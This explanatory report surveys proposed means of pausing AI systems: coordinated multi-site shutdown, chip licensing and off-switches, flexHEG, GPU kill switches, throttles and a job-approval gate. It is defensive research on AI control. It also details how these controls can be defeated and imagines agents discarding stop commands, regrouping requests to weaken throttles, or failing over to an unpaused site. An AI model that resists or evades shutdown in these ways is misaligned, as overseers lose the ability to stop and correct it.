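The NCSC published this as interim advice and expects formal guidance to replace it. The measures are sensible, but the advice isn't evidence that any particular switch works. Organisations can also reduce the problem by using fewer agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which US agencies co-authored, recommends considering lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks.

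### Pausing one service at three sites

Suppose the company with the coding agent now runs 300 agents from three sites. Sites A and B share the work, while site C is on standby with the weights on disk. Any one site can handle the full load. Each agent issues a command every ten seconds, so together they issue 30 per second. Every site has a separate controller that can cut the network and the power to the GPU racks. This setup is an illustration, and no one has reported building it.

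If staff stop only site A, the service moves its work to B. If they then take five minutes to stop B and another five to stop C, the agents can issue up to 18,000 more commands over about ten minutes. If all three controllers act within five seconds of the order, the agents issue no more than 150.

| Site | Before the pause | If staff stop only site A | If all three controllers act together |
|---|---|---|---|
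| A | Runs half the agents | Stops | Cuts the network and the link to the model |
| B | Runs half the agents | Takes over A's work | Cuts the network and the link to the model |
| C | On standby | Can start if B fails | Keeps the GPU racks switched off |

The company could carry out the pause in this order:

1. The people with authority to pause the service send one signed order to all three controllers. It travels over a network that the service's administrators don't control.
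2. The controllers at A and B cut the agents' connections to the outside world and to the model. At the same moment, C's controller locks the power to its GPU racks, so the failover software can't start the model there.
3. Staff copy any evidence they need from memory at A and B. The controllers then switch off the GPU racks at a fixed time, whether or not the servers report that they are ready.
4. Working from a separate computer, staff cancel the agents' passwords, access keys and open sessions at outside services. They start this during step 2, because a copy of an agent elsewhere could still use those credentials.
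5. Staff disable any other copies of the model, such as those on the research cluster or with a cloud partner.
6. Staff use logs from outside the three sites to trace what the agents did before the pause. They cancel scheduled jobs, shut down rented servers and warn any organisation whose systems the agents may have changed.
7. Staff check the controllers' own power and traffic meters, and ask outside services whether the agents' credentials still work. They don't rely on the agents' or servers' reports that everything has stopped.

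Suppose somebody has cut the cable, so the order can't reach site C. Its controller also switches off the GPU racks after 60 seconds without a regular heartbeat signal from the control console. Loading a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, so the racks lose power before C's model is ready. If C had kept the model loaded for faster failover, it could have taken over all 300 agents and issued up to 1,800 commands in those 60 seconds.

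But the heartbeat makes the service less reliable. If the console fails for more than a minute, all three sites stop, even though the company uses three sites to avoid a single point of failure. The company could run a second console as a backup, or allow ten minutes without a heartbeat instead of one. With a ten-minute limit, a site that has lost contact and keeps its model loaded could issue up to 18,000 commands, as many as when staff stopped the sites one by one.

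Cleaning up may take much longer than stopping the service. In the hour before the pause, the agents issued 108,000 commands. If 2% of them started something that keeps running by itself, staff have 2,160 items to trace. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends credentials with a time limit, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the credentials expired after, say, 15 minutes, many leftover jobs could no longer use the agents' access. Expiry wouldn't remove a program that an agent had already installed on another company's server.

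## Can a chip be made to stop when its permission expires?

A controller can pause only the machines it is connected to, so it can't stop chips that someone has stolen, smuggled or set up at a secret site. If a chip needs a licence to run, the limit applies wherever the chip is. The licence is a signed message that lets the chip run for a limited time or amount of work. It acts as a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself and doesn't need a constant connection to the issuer.

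Intel already sells something similar. Its On Demand service, which O'Gara and colleagues cite, unlocks certain functions of a processor when the customer buys a licence. Enforcing a pause through a licence is harder, because the chip's owner, or an AI system running on the chip, may have strong reasons to keep the chip running.

### Licensing through firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, outlines a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. It works in four steps:

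1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The chip won't start with any other firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator's signature is genuine, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a usage counter. Without a valid licence, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
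4. The counter goes down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, the licence lasts just under a week. An owner who slows the clock makes the licence last longer but gets no more computing from it.

The design has several single points of failure. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing key, or recruits an employee who can use it, can produce firmware without the licence check. Anyone with the regulator's key can write unlimited licences. A bug in a single genuine release can also defeat the check, because a chip without the fix can keep running the faulty version indefinitely. In 2021, for example, NVIDIA limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a genuine driver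 that removed the limit from one model.

An attacker with physical access can replace the firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this the most common physical attack on firmware protected by secure boot. An attacker could also target the usage counter or the halting mechanism, since defeating either makes the licence irrelevant.

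If the chip records used licences in ordinary flash memory, its owner can restore an earlier copy of the record and use the same licence again. Tiny fuses that the chip burns permanently would prevent this, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so a chip could keep running for that long after a pause was ordered. The chip could instead generate a random request whenever it needs permission, which avoids keeping a record but makes the system more complex.

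Owners could also save up unused licences before a pause. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

In 2024 Petrie thought a proof of concept might take three months and deployment a year. NVIDIA's documentation implied that its H100 chip already had the most important security features, but it did not indicate how much protected memory was free. Two years later, Ansari rated licensing built on existing commercial security hardware as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could resist a hostile state still required R&D.

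### Thousands of switches inside the chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch, from 2025, moves the licence check out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple function that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. The blocks work independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so the function it controls doesn't work.
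2. The block generates a random nonce. The chip sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce and returns the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its function until it receives another licence.

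An agent that has taken over the server can't raise the allowance with a software command. It can ask for more licences, but the authority can refuse.

A new licence lets the chip resume, so this counts as a pause if the chip's work is not lost. Each block counts its own operations, so the blocks may stop at slightly different times, and a chip with only some blocks running could produce wrong results. The software would need to save the model before the first block stops.

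Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, almost all of them for checking signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie uses the same percentage for the chip's area, but many of a GPU's transistors are in memory, which is packed more tightly than ordinary logic. The blocks and their wiring could therefore take up more than 0.5% of the area, though even several times that would be modest. Petrie expects more trouble from the layout, since engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a chip without delaying the signals around them.

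### Why many switches favour the defender

Attackers usually have an advantage in computer security because they need only one way in. The off-switch gives the defender the advantage, because an attacker has to defeat most or all of its blocks without damaging the functions they control.

Suppose a voltage glitch tricks a block into accepting a false licence 1% of the time. If the attacker gets one attempt at each of 1,000 blocks, the chance of tricking them all is 1 in 10<sup>2000</sup>. But a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance until the chip uses it, so an attacker who can keep trying needs about 100 attempts per block, or 100,000 for the whole chip. Petrie suggests adding glitch detectors that reset the allowance. Without them, the attacker can work through the blocks one at a time.

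The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A shared flaw gives the attacker back the usual advantage:

- If the signature check wrongly accepts a certain malformed licence, every copy of the circuit will accept it.
- If the blocks trust the same public key, whoever steals the matching private key can unlock them all.
- If heat or a change in voltage makes all the random number generators predictable, an attacker may be able to make old nonces recur and reuse their licences.
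- If some route through the chip has no block on it, software that uses only that route doesn't need a licence.

Optimisation pressure makes the last flaw more likely to matter. Developers increasingly use AI to make code run faster and more cheaply. A program tuned to get the most work from each licence could end up using an unmetered route even if nobody was looking for a way round the switch.

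To deal with shared flaws, Petrie mainly proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind replaces the random nonce with a block number and a counter, which it advances by burning a fuse. Over five years, each block would need about 2,000 fuses for daily renewal and about 263,000 for renewal every ten minutes, so this kind suits only infrequent renewal. Another kind uses a secret key that the block shares with the authority, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures.

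A third kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that a valid licence must contain. Assuming monthly licences, Petrie calculates that an attacker who had recorded them all for five years would know half the secret. The attacker would then have to guess the other 25 bits to break a block, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

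That looks optimistic if each failed guess brings a new nonce, because some nonces will pick mostly bits the attacker knows. On average the attacker gets each bit right three times in four, so a guess succeeds with probability 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, the attacker would need around 20 days to succeed. They would still have to do this for every block, but these blocks are better as a backup for the others than as the only protection.

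### Faster pauses need more licences

A pause takes effect only when the allowance runs out, so pausing quickly requires small allowances and frequent renewals. The open research questions that O'Gara and colleagues list include how large each licence should be and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

To estimate the risk of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and renews each block's licence twice a day, which takes 2 billion licences a day. Renewing every ten minutes would take 144 billion a day, or about 1.7 million signatures a second. Petrie's area estimate assumes 10,000 blocks per chip, which would make these totals ten times higher.

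| Time between renewals | Average delay | Longest delay | Signatures per second, one per block | Signatures per second, one per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 23,000 | 23 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 278,000 | 278 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.7 million | 1,700 |

One core of a modern processor can produce tens of thousands of signatures a second, so roughly a hundred cores could handle the fastest rate in the table. The bigger drawback is that the signing key has to be in use all day, on a system that processes too many requests for people to review.

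Batching would reduce the number of signatures. The authority could combine the 1,000 nonces from a chip into a single hash and sign that. Each block would receive the signature along with a short proof that its own nonce was included. If the authority combines the nonces in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, the proof needs only ten hashes, because 2<sup>10</sup> is just over 1,000. This is a standard technique, although Petrie doesn't discuss it. Batching would make each block larger, since the block would have to compute hashes as well as check a signature. The blocks would also still need separate nonces, because an attacker who could repeat a shared nonce would unlock the whole chip.

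Using fewer blocks per chip also reduces the number of signatures needed, but it leaves an attacker proportionally fewer circuits to defeat. With 100 blocks instead of 1,000, ten-minute renewal needs about 170,000 signatures a second. A compromise would be to keep all 1,000 blocks and renew ten of them every ten minutes and the rest twice a day. That needs about 40,000 signatures a second, and an attacker who defeated the ten frequently renewed blocks would delay the pause by at most 12 hours.

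Ten-minute renewal would also be as vulnerable to outages as the ten-minute lease on a model's weights. It would be even harder at sites with no internet connection, where someone would have to carry nonces out and licences back 144 times a day. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip and acknowledges that companies may worry about secrets leaving with them.

The delays in the table also assume that a chip never holds more than one licence's worth of allowance. Because the blocks count operations instead of time, an owner could request several licences in a row, leave the chip switched on but idle, and save the allowance for later. To prevent this, the authority would have to ration licences or the blocks would have to cap the allowance they store. Rationing is difficult because a random nonce doesn't reveal which chip it came from, so an owner with approved chips could submit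 nonces from smuggled chips. The authority would need to limit the number of nonces from each owner or require proof of the chip's identity.

Cutting the power at known sites pauses chips faster, without frequent licence renewal. A chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power, so a controller that briefly switches off the racks also cancels any permission the chips had left. The servers may restart automatically, but the chips can't work until the authority issues new licences. Issuing licences twice a day could therefore be enough. Chips at sites with a controller would pause almost immediately, and missing chips would stop within 12 hours.

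### Rules that can change

The two licensing designs stop all the work on a chip, but flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) could pause some kinds of work and leave the rest running. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor, now called the guarantee processor. This processor would read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and block whatever the rules forbid. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

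In the strongest version, all data must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The AI chip can then be a black box, because the guarantee processor controls what it receives. Authorities can change the rules with a software update, which the guarantee processor accepts only if a quorum of approved parties has signed it.

A pause that stops only training runs above a certain size, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, requires counting operations across every chip in a run. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a list of the chips that contributed to its data and how many operations each performed. The processor attaches this list to any data it sends, and the receiver keeps the highest figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs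 1,000 more and sends it back. The list gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as new data, which would restart the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back unexplained outside data for about three months. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in steps of 10<sup>26</sup> would then take at least 30 months, which would greatly slow a developer down but wouldn't stop a patient one.

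#### How quickly flexHEG could pause a chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests blocking any chip that misses a regular update, which might be due every three months. If the authorities withheld the next update to impose a pause, chips would keep running for up to three months, or six weeks on average. The authorities could shorten the interval, but the change would take effect on a chip only when its owner installed an update. An owner who expected a pause could delay installing it until the old deadline, so the interval has to be short before a pause is needed.

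The guarantee processor could also require ordinary short licences. With one processor per chip, renewing the licences of a million chips every ten minutes takes about 1,700 signatures a second without batching. But an attacker then has to defeat only one processor instead of 1,000 blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would protect against a flaw in any one of them.

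A safeguard against abuse may limit how far a pause can go. Chip owners might fear that the authorities would use updates to impose ever stricter rules, so the 2024 proposal considers letting every chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips. A pause could not then stop a model that runs on fewer connected chips than the maximum.

#### What exists so far

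In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 a unit. The proof of concept wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, a much more limited function than controlling everything the chip receives.

The full interlock could slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between GPUs would take computing equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity, and that encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%. Ansari considers it an open question how much routing everything through the guarantee processor would reduce performance.

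Replacing the server's network card with a guarantee processor would be easier, because it doesn't require redesigning the AI chip. The processor could disrupt a large training run by blocking traffic between servers. But it wouldn't necessarily stop the GPUs inside one server, which can exchange data without the network card.

### Comparing the designs

Ansari prefers a guarantee processor for international agreements, because one sealed enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across an exposed chip. Petrie argues for the blocks because an attacker who gets through one barrier has achieved very little. Petrie also lists enclosures as an extra defence for the blocks, so the two could be used together to avoid relying completely on either.

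| | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks permission | Firmware on the chip | Thousands of circuits in the chip | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure |
| Main weakness | One stolen key, bug or successful glitch | A flaw that the blocks share | One processor and one enclosure to defeat |
| What a pause can stop | The whole chip | The whole chip | The whole chip or selected work |
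| State in late 2026 | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal with a partial prototype |
| Can it reach installed chips? | Yes, if owners install the update | No | Only in a weaker, add-on form |

The off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more by an opponent that might spend $1 billion. Unlocking a few dozen chips at great expense wouldn't defeat that purpose. This standard is reasonable for a pause in training, which needs huge numbers of chips, but it is too low for stopping a finished model. A terabyte of weights fits on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus a few more for working space. A thief who had stolen such a model could perhaps run it by unlocking only 20 chips.

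### How long it takes to replace existing chips

A switch inside new chips has no effect on the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI development, based on figures from Epoch AI, a research institute. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started at the end of 2026, it would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. The embedded off-switch would face a similar wait because it also needs a new chip design.

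Ansari allows 18 months to four years to develop new chips and another four years for them to spread widely, which is the slower CNAS estimate. The total is five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Even on the shorter timeline, new hardware will miss the 2027 target.

Old chips lose importance mainly because companies buy so many new ones. Petrie cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had a switch, the chips without one would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If the total doubled only every 20 months, their share would be about 32% and 20% at those same points.

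Even a small share could matter, because the old chips would still be there and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a plan for a worldwide pause that combines offline licensing with export controls and a registry that tracks chips. They also acknowledge that not all the mechanisms that need new hardware are ready to deploy.

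Firmware licensing is the only one of the three designs that could reach most installed chips without new equipment. But the owners would have to install it, and they have little reason to volunteer for a system that can switch off their chips. Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, or a condition of keeping the warranty or buying more chips. These measures could work on large companies that need new chips every year, but they would have much less effect on smugglers, who have no warranty to lose and can keep the old firmware.

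## Can a running chip be stopped or slowed by a protected command?

A chip that runs on expiring licences may keep working for hours after someone orders a pause. A command sent directly to a running chip can take effect in microseconds, if it arrives and no software on the machine can forge it or disable the circuit that carries it out. Princeton researchers published two such designs in 2026, one to halt a GPU and one to slow it down. A design from November 2026 instead makes an accelerator wait for approval before each piece of work.

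### A kill switch inside the GPU

In Forzani's design, a small circuit inside the GPU checks data on its way to memory. To stop the chip, a trusted monitor outside the GPU sends a 64-byte message, which the circuit detects among the ordinary data. The point where the circuit taps the memory connection is not visible to the operating system or the model. The circuit has no software interface, so an administrator has no setting to change.

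The message uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method that encrypts data and adds a short code, called a tag, that reveals any alteration. The circuit checks the tag with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter to make sure the message isn't a repeat. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables or slows the chip's computation. The next valid message reverses the change.

The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the 1,410 MHz of an NVIDIA A100, so nearly all the delay in a real pause would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Forzani estimates that the circuit takes up less than a millionth of the GPU's area, about the size of one or two of the blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch. However, an attacker would have to defeat only this one circuit, instead of the thousands of blocks in Petrie's design.

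Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language for two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both designs, the circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeats and switched correctly between its two states. These tests check the circuit's logic, but they can't show how a manufactured chip would respond to a voltage glitch.

The stored key is another weakness. Most of Petrie's blocks hold only a public key, but Forzani's design uses a secret key that can create commands as well as check them. Anyone who extracts that key can write valid commands for every chip that shares it, so a manufacturer should give each chip its own key and protect the list of keys very carefully. NVIDIA opposes built-in switches partly because of this kind of risk. It cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the authorities a built-in way to read messages.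 Researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

### If the message never arrives

Like any stop command, Forzani's message has no effect if an adversary blocks it. For this reason, Petrie rejected "off" signals for hidden, offline chips. The message could also be blocked inside a company's own data centre, because it reaches the GPU as data, and the software that handles the data could drop it.

Forzani proposes hiding the command in ordinary-looking sentences. Language models represent the meaning of text as long lists of numbers, and Forzani chooses sentences whose numbers encode the command. Decoding it takes a full run of a language model, so a simple filter can't recognise it. But Forzani found that the sentences are odd enough for a language model to detect, and that the decoding program behaves differently from normal use of the model. A capable agent that screened its own input might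 therefore find the command and discard it.

Using one kind of message to both stop and restart the chip creates a further problem. Suppose the monitor sends a stop message, sees no effect and sends another. Software on the machine that held back the first message can then deliver both in order, so the chip stops and immediately restarts. The counter doesn't prevent this, because neither message is a replay. Using separate "stop" and "run" commands would prevent it.

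Requiring regular "keep running" messages would deal with blocked commands, but would bring back the outages and delays of expiring licences. No messaging scheme helps if the agent evades the detector, because the monitor then never sends a command.

### Slowing the model instead

Ma and Forzani's throttles restrict the GPU's memory system. The researchers tested them on a simulated A100, using matrix multiplications of the sizes found in the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

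A language model reads the whole prompt at once during prefill, then produces its reply one token at a time during decode. Prefill uses each piece of data in many calculations, so it benefits from a large cache close to the processor cores. Decode does little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so it has less work while it waits for the next one.

The two phases therefore respond to different restrictions. The main restrictions are on the L2 cache, which stores recently used data and is shared by all the cores. Its associativity is the number of slots in which it can place a given piece of data, and cutting the slots from 16 to two leaves an eighth of the cache usable. Each core also has its own small, fast store, called shared memory. The table shows how much speed each phase lost at the strictest setting, with the resource cut to an eighth or the delay made eight times longer.

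| What the throttle changes | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| L2 associativity | 80% | 3% |
| Rate of L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |
| Clock speed of the chip's internal network | 87% | 59% |

Ma and Forzani selected the first four throttles and left out clock speeds, because these also slow other kinds of work. The selected throttles generally slowed six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, much less than they slowed the language model. One physics simulation was an exception because it also relies on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

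### Why one throttle isn't enough

An agent alternates between reading (prefill) and writing (decode), so a throttle that slows only one phase has less effect on tasks dominated by the other. Suppose a task normally takes an hour, split equally between the two phases. Adding L2 delay alone, which slows decode, stretches the task to about three hours. If the task is nine-tenths prefill, the same throttle stretches it to less than an hour and a half. Cutting L2 associativity as well fixes this by slowing prefill too.

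How well each throttle works also depends on how many requests the server software processes together. As that number grows, decode starts to behave like prefill. In the simulations, added L2 delay worked best on small groups and the other three throttles worked best on large ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. An agent that controlled the server could therefore weaken a delay-only throttle by grouping more requests.

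Ma and Forzani argue that software can't get round their throttles because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware and have little room for improvement. This is plausible when several throttles are active, but it is inferred from how the programs work. A stronger test would use an optimiser to search for faster programs on the throttled chip.

Adding throttles often brings diminishing returns. If two throttles each halve the speed and act independently, a quarter of the speed remains. Most pairs left more speed than independent throttles would, because the second bottleneck had less effect when the first already limited the speed. A few pairs left less. For prefill, cutting cache associativity sends more requests to main memory, so also slowing main memory has a larger effect than it would alone.

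The paper scores each pair with this formula, where *P* is performance with throttle *a*, throttle *b*, both or neither:

score = log(*P*<sub>ab</sub> × *P*<sub>base</sub> / (*P*<sub>a</sub> × *P*<sub>b</sub>))

It says that a positive score means the pair amplify each other. The formula as written gives pairs that amplify each other a negative score, so the description fits only if *P* means running time instead of performance.

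### Circuit cost and settling time

The throttles need very little extra circuitry. Ma and Forzani count flip-flops, which store one bit each. The associativity throttle needs 5,120 for all eight settings together, although Ma and Forzani describe this as the number per setting. The delay throttle needs 10,680, the response limiter needs 10,400, and the shared-memory throttle needs none. The total of 26,200 is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

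The figure for the delay throttle may be too low. It assumes one buffer for each section of the L2 cache, and each buffer holds a request for up to 1,600 cycles. If the next request has to wait for the buffer to empty, the circuit limits the flow of data as well as delaying it, and prefill would probably slow by much more than 3%. Avoiding that would take more buffers than the figure assumes.

Each throttle switches on in a single cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prefill, settling took about 5,000 cycles for the shared-memory throttle and up to 7,000 for the response limiter. The associativity throttle took about 80,000 because data already in the cache stays usable until new data replaces it. The paper equates 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz with about 50 milliseconds, but they take about 57 microseconds, nearly a thousand times less.

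All these speeds come from simulation. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, also designed and tested the shared-memory throttle as a circuit description, but nobody has reported a chip with any of the four mechanisms.

### What a throttled model can still do

Ma and Forzani call their method "AI capability control" and define capability as a combination of the quality of a model's output and how fast the model produces it. A throttle reduces capability under this definition because it slows the output, but it mostly doesn't reduce capability in the ordinary sense of what a model is able to do.

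Cutting a chip's speed by 80% makes an hour of work take five hours. The model's weights stay the same, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that a throttled model can deliver work of the same quality more slowly. A model that could find a flaw in a bank's software can still find it, unless somebody uses the extra four hours to stop it. Ma and Forzani add that an AI might switch to a weaker model to keep up its speed, but an agent with no deadline has no reason to do that.

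Throttling a chip matters more when the work has a deadline. A model that reasons at length before answering can do less reasoning in a fixed time, so its answers may get worse. An attacker who relies on the chip may be too slow to beat a security team. But an operator can handle about as many requests with five chips throttled to a fifth of full speed as with one unthrottled chip, though each reply takes longer.

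### When a slowdown beats a halt

Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, and staff need 30 minutes to check it. A harmless agent does 1 unit of useful work a minute, while a harmful one does 12 units of damage a minute. The expected loss is 36 units if the agent is left running (0.1 × 12 × 30) and 27 units if it is halted (0.9 × 30). An 80% slowdown allows six minutes' worth of activity, so the expected loss is 28.8 units (0.1 × 12 × 6 + 0.9 × 24), which is worse than halting.

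If damage and lost work both vary linearly with how much the agent does, the total loss from slowing it to one-fifth speed is always one-fifth of the loss from letting it run plus four-fifths of the loss from halting it. Either running it at full speed or halting it will therefore be at least as good as slowing it.

The result changes if halting has a fixed cost, such as dropped customer sessions or a long restart. Suppose this cost is 15 units:

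| Response to the alarm | Average cost if halting has no fixed cost | Average cost if halting has a fixed cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | 36 | 36 |
| Slow it by 80% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Halt it | 27 | 42 |

A slowdown can also be the better option if it reduces damage by a larger factor than it reduces speed. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds is hard for a person to follow, but if it were slowed to one every 50 seconds, somebody could perhaps check each command before it takes effect. This wouldn't work for 300 such agents, which would still issue six commands a second between them.

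A slowdown is therefore better when the alarm is uncertain and other people depend on the system, especially if the chip is also doing unrelated work. A halt is better when the alarm is probably right or when a few more actions could cause serious harm. OpenAI could use both in its 30-minute review, slowing the chip automatically when the alarm sounds and halting it if staff can't show that the alarm is false. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and an automatic slowdown could cover the less severe ones.

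The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, gives slowdowns less weight than its sponsor does. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues for a graduated response: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". His example is an export-control directive of June 2026, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown. But the bill requires companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off or suspend its users, and shut it down. It lists throttling only among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and that risk is the strongest reason to slow a system before halting it.

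Neither list specifies hardware, so a company could probably comply with a software rate limit that its own administrators could remove. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in late November Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in the session after the November elections.

### Approving every job

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between a processor and an AI accelerator. Normally, the processor's software starts a job by writing values into the accelerator's registers, which are small stores for its settings. The values specify where to find the data, where to put the result and how large the matrices are, and the last one starts the accelerator. The accelerator doesn't check whether the values belong together, so faulty or hostile software can change one of them or run an old job again.

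With the gate in place, a job goes through four steps:

1. An authority on a separate circuit board prepares the job's 12 register values, encrypts them, and adds a tag and a sequence number.
2. The processor passes this sealed job to the gate. It has no other connection to the accelerator's registers.
3. The gate decrypts the whole job and holds it while it checks the tag. It also checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has already accepted.
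4. The gate records the number as used, then writes the values to the accelerator, with the start instruction last.

Holding the whole job matters because software could otherwise combine parts of two approved jobs. El-Hadedy tried this 11,000 times in a software model. When the gate checked each value separately and passed it on, 8,000 attempts started an unapproved job, but none did when the gate checked whole jobs.

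El-Hadedy built the gate on a Zynq-7020, a small chip that combines a processor with an FPGA, circuits that engineers can configure after manufacture. The accelerator ran a 30-layer version of the small language model SmolLM2, which needs 210 jobs for each pass. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. After every block, it released a new approved job.

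A mathematical proof covers situations the tests didn't reach, such as software writing to the gate while it is busy. When El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the gate's code, the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof assumes that the encryption circuit works correctly, which El-Hadedy checked separately against standard test cases.

El-Hadedy designed the gate to keep unapproved jobs out, but it could also enforce a pause. If the authority stops approving jobs, the accelerator finishes its current one and then sits idle. The prototype's jobs typically took between 0.7 and 2.1 milliseconds, so the pause would be almost immediate. However, approvals don't expire during a session. If the authority had issued 210 in advance, enough for one pass of the model, the software could save them and run that pass at any time during the session. For a fast pause, the authority has to approve jobs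 one at a time or in small batches.

Approving every job separately could be slow. The gate adds only about 10 microseconds to each job, but El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the authority takes to prepare and deliver an approval. If that took a millisecond and the accelerator had to wait each time, a pass through the model would take 0.21 seconds longer. A data-centre GPU runs far more work than this accelerator, so each approval would probably have to cover a much larger job.

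The gate also doesn't check the data. It fixes the addresses and matrix sizes, but the processor's software supplies the numbers at those addresses, so someone could load different weights of the same size and run another model under the same approvals. A pause that stops every job would still work, but the authority couldn't use the gate to pause one model and allow another.

### Who can alter the chip, and who supplies the trigger?

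All three designs assume that a trusted party controls the trigger and that the adversary can't change the enforcement circuit. They differ in how much those assumptions cover.

| | Forzani's kill switch | Ma and Forzani's throttles | El-Hadedy's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be unable to alter the circuit | Any software, including the operating system | Any software, and people with physical access | Any untrusted software |
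| Who supplies the trigger | An outside monitor with a secret key | An outside authority or a detector on the chip | A separate board that approves each job |
| If someone blocks the outside signal | The chip keeps running | The chip stays at full speed | The chip stops once its approved jobs run out |
| State in late 2026 | Circuit code, tested on two small GPU designs | Simulation, with circuit code for one throttle | Working prototype on a small chip |

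El-Hadedy's gate has the best evidence and stops the accelerator when someone blocks the signal, but its assumption about who can alter the chip is the hardest to meet. On the Zynq-7000 family, the processor's software can reset the FPGA or load a configuration that omits the gate. El-Hadedy says a finished product must restrict these powers to a protected part of the processor, which the prototype doesn't do. An administrator with full control of the prototype could therefore remove the gate without breaking its encryption. El-Hadedy also excludes physical attacks.

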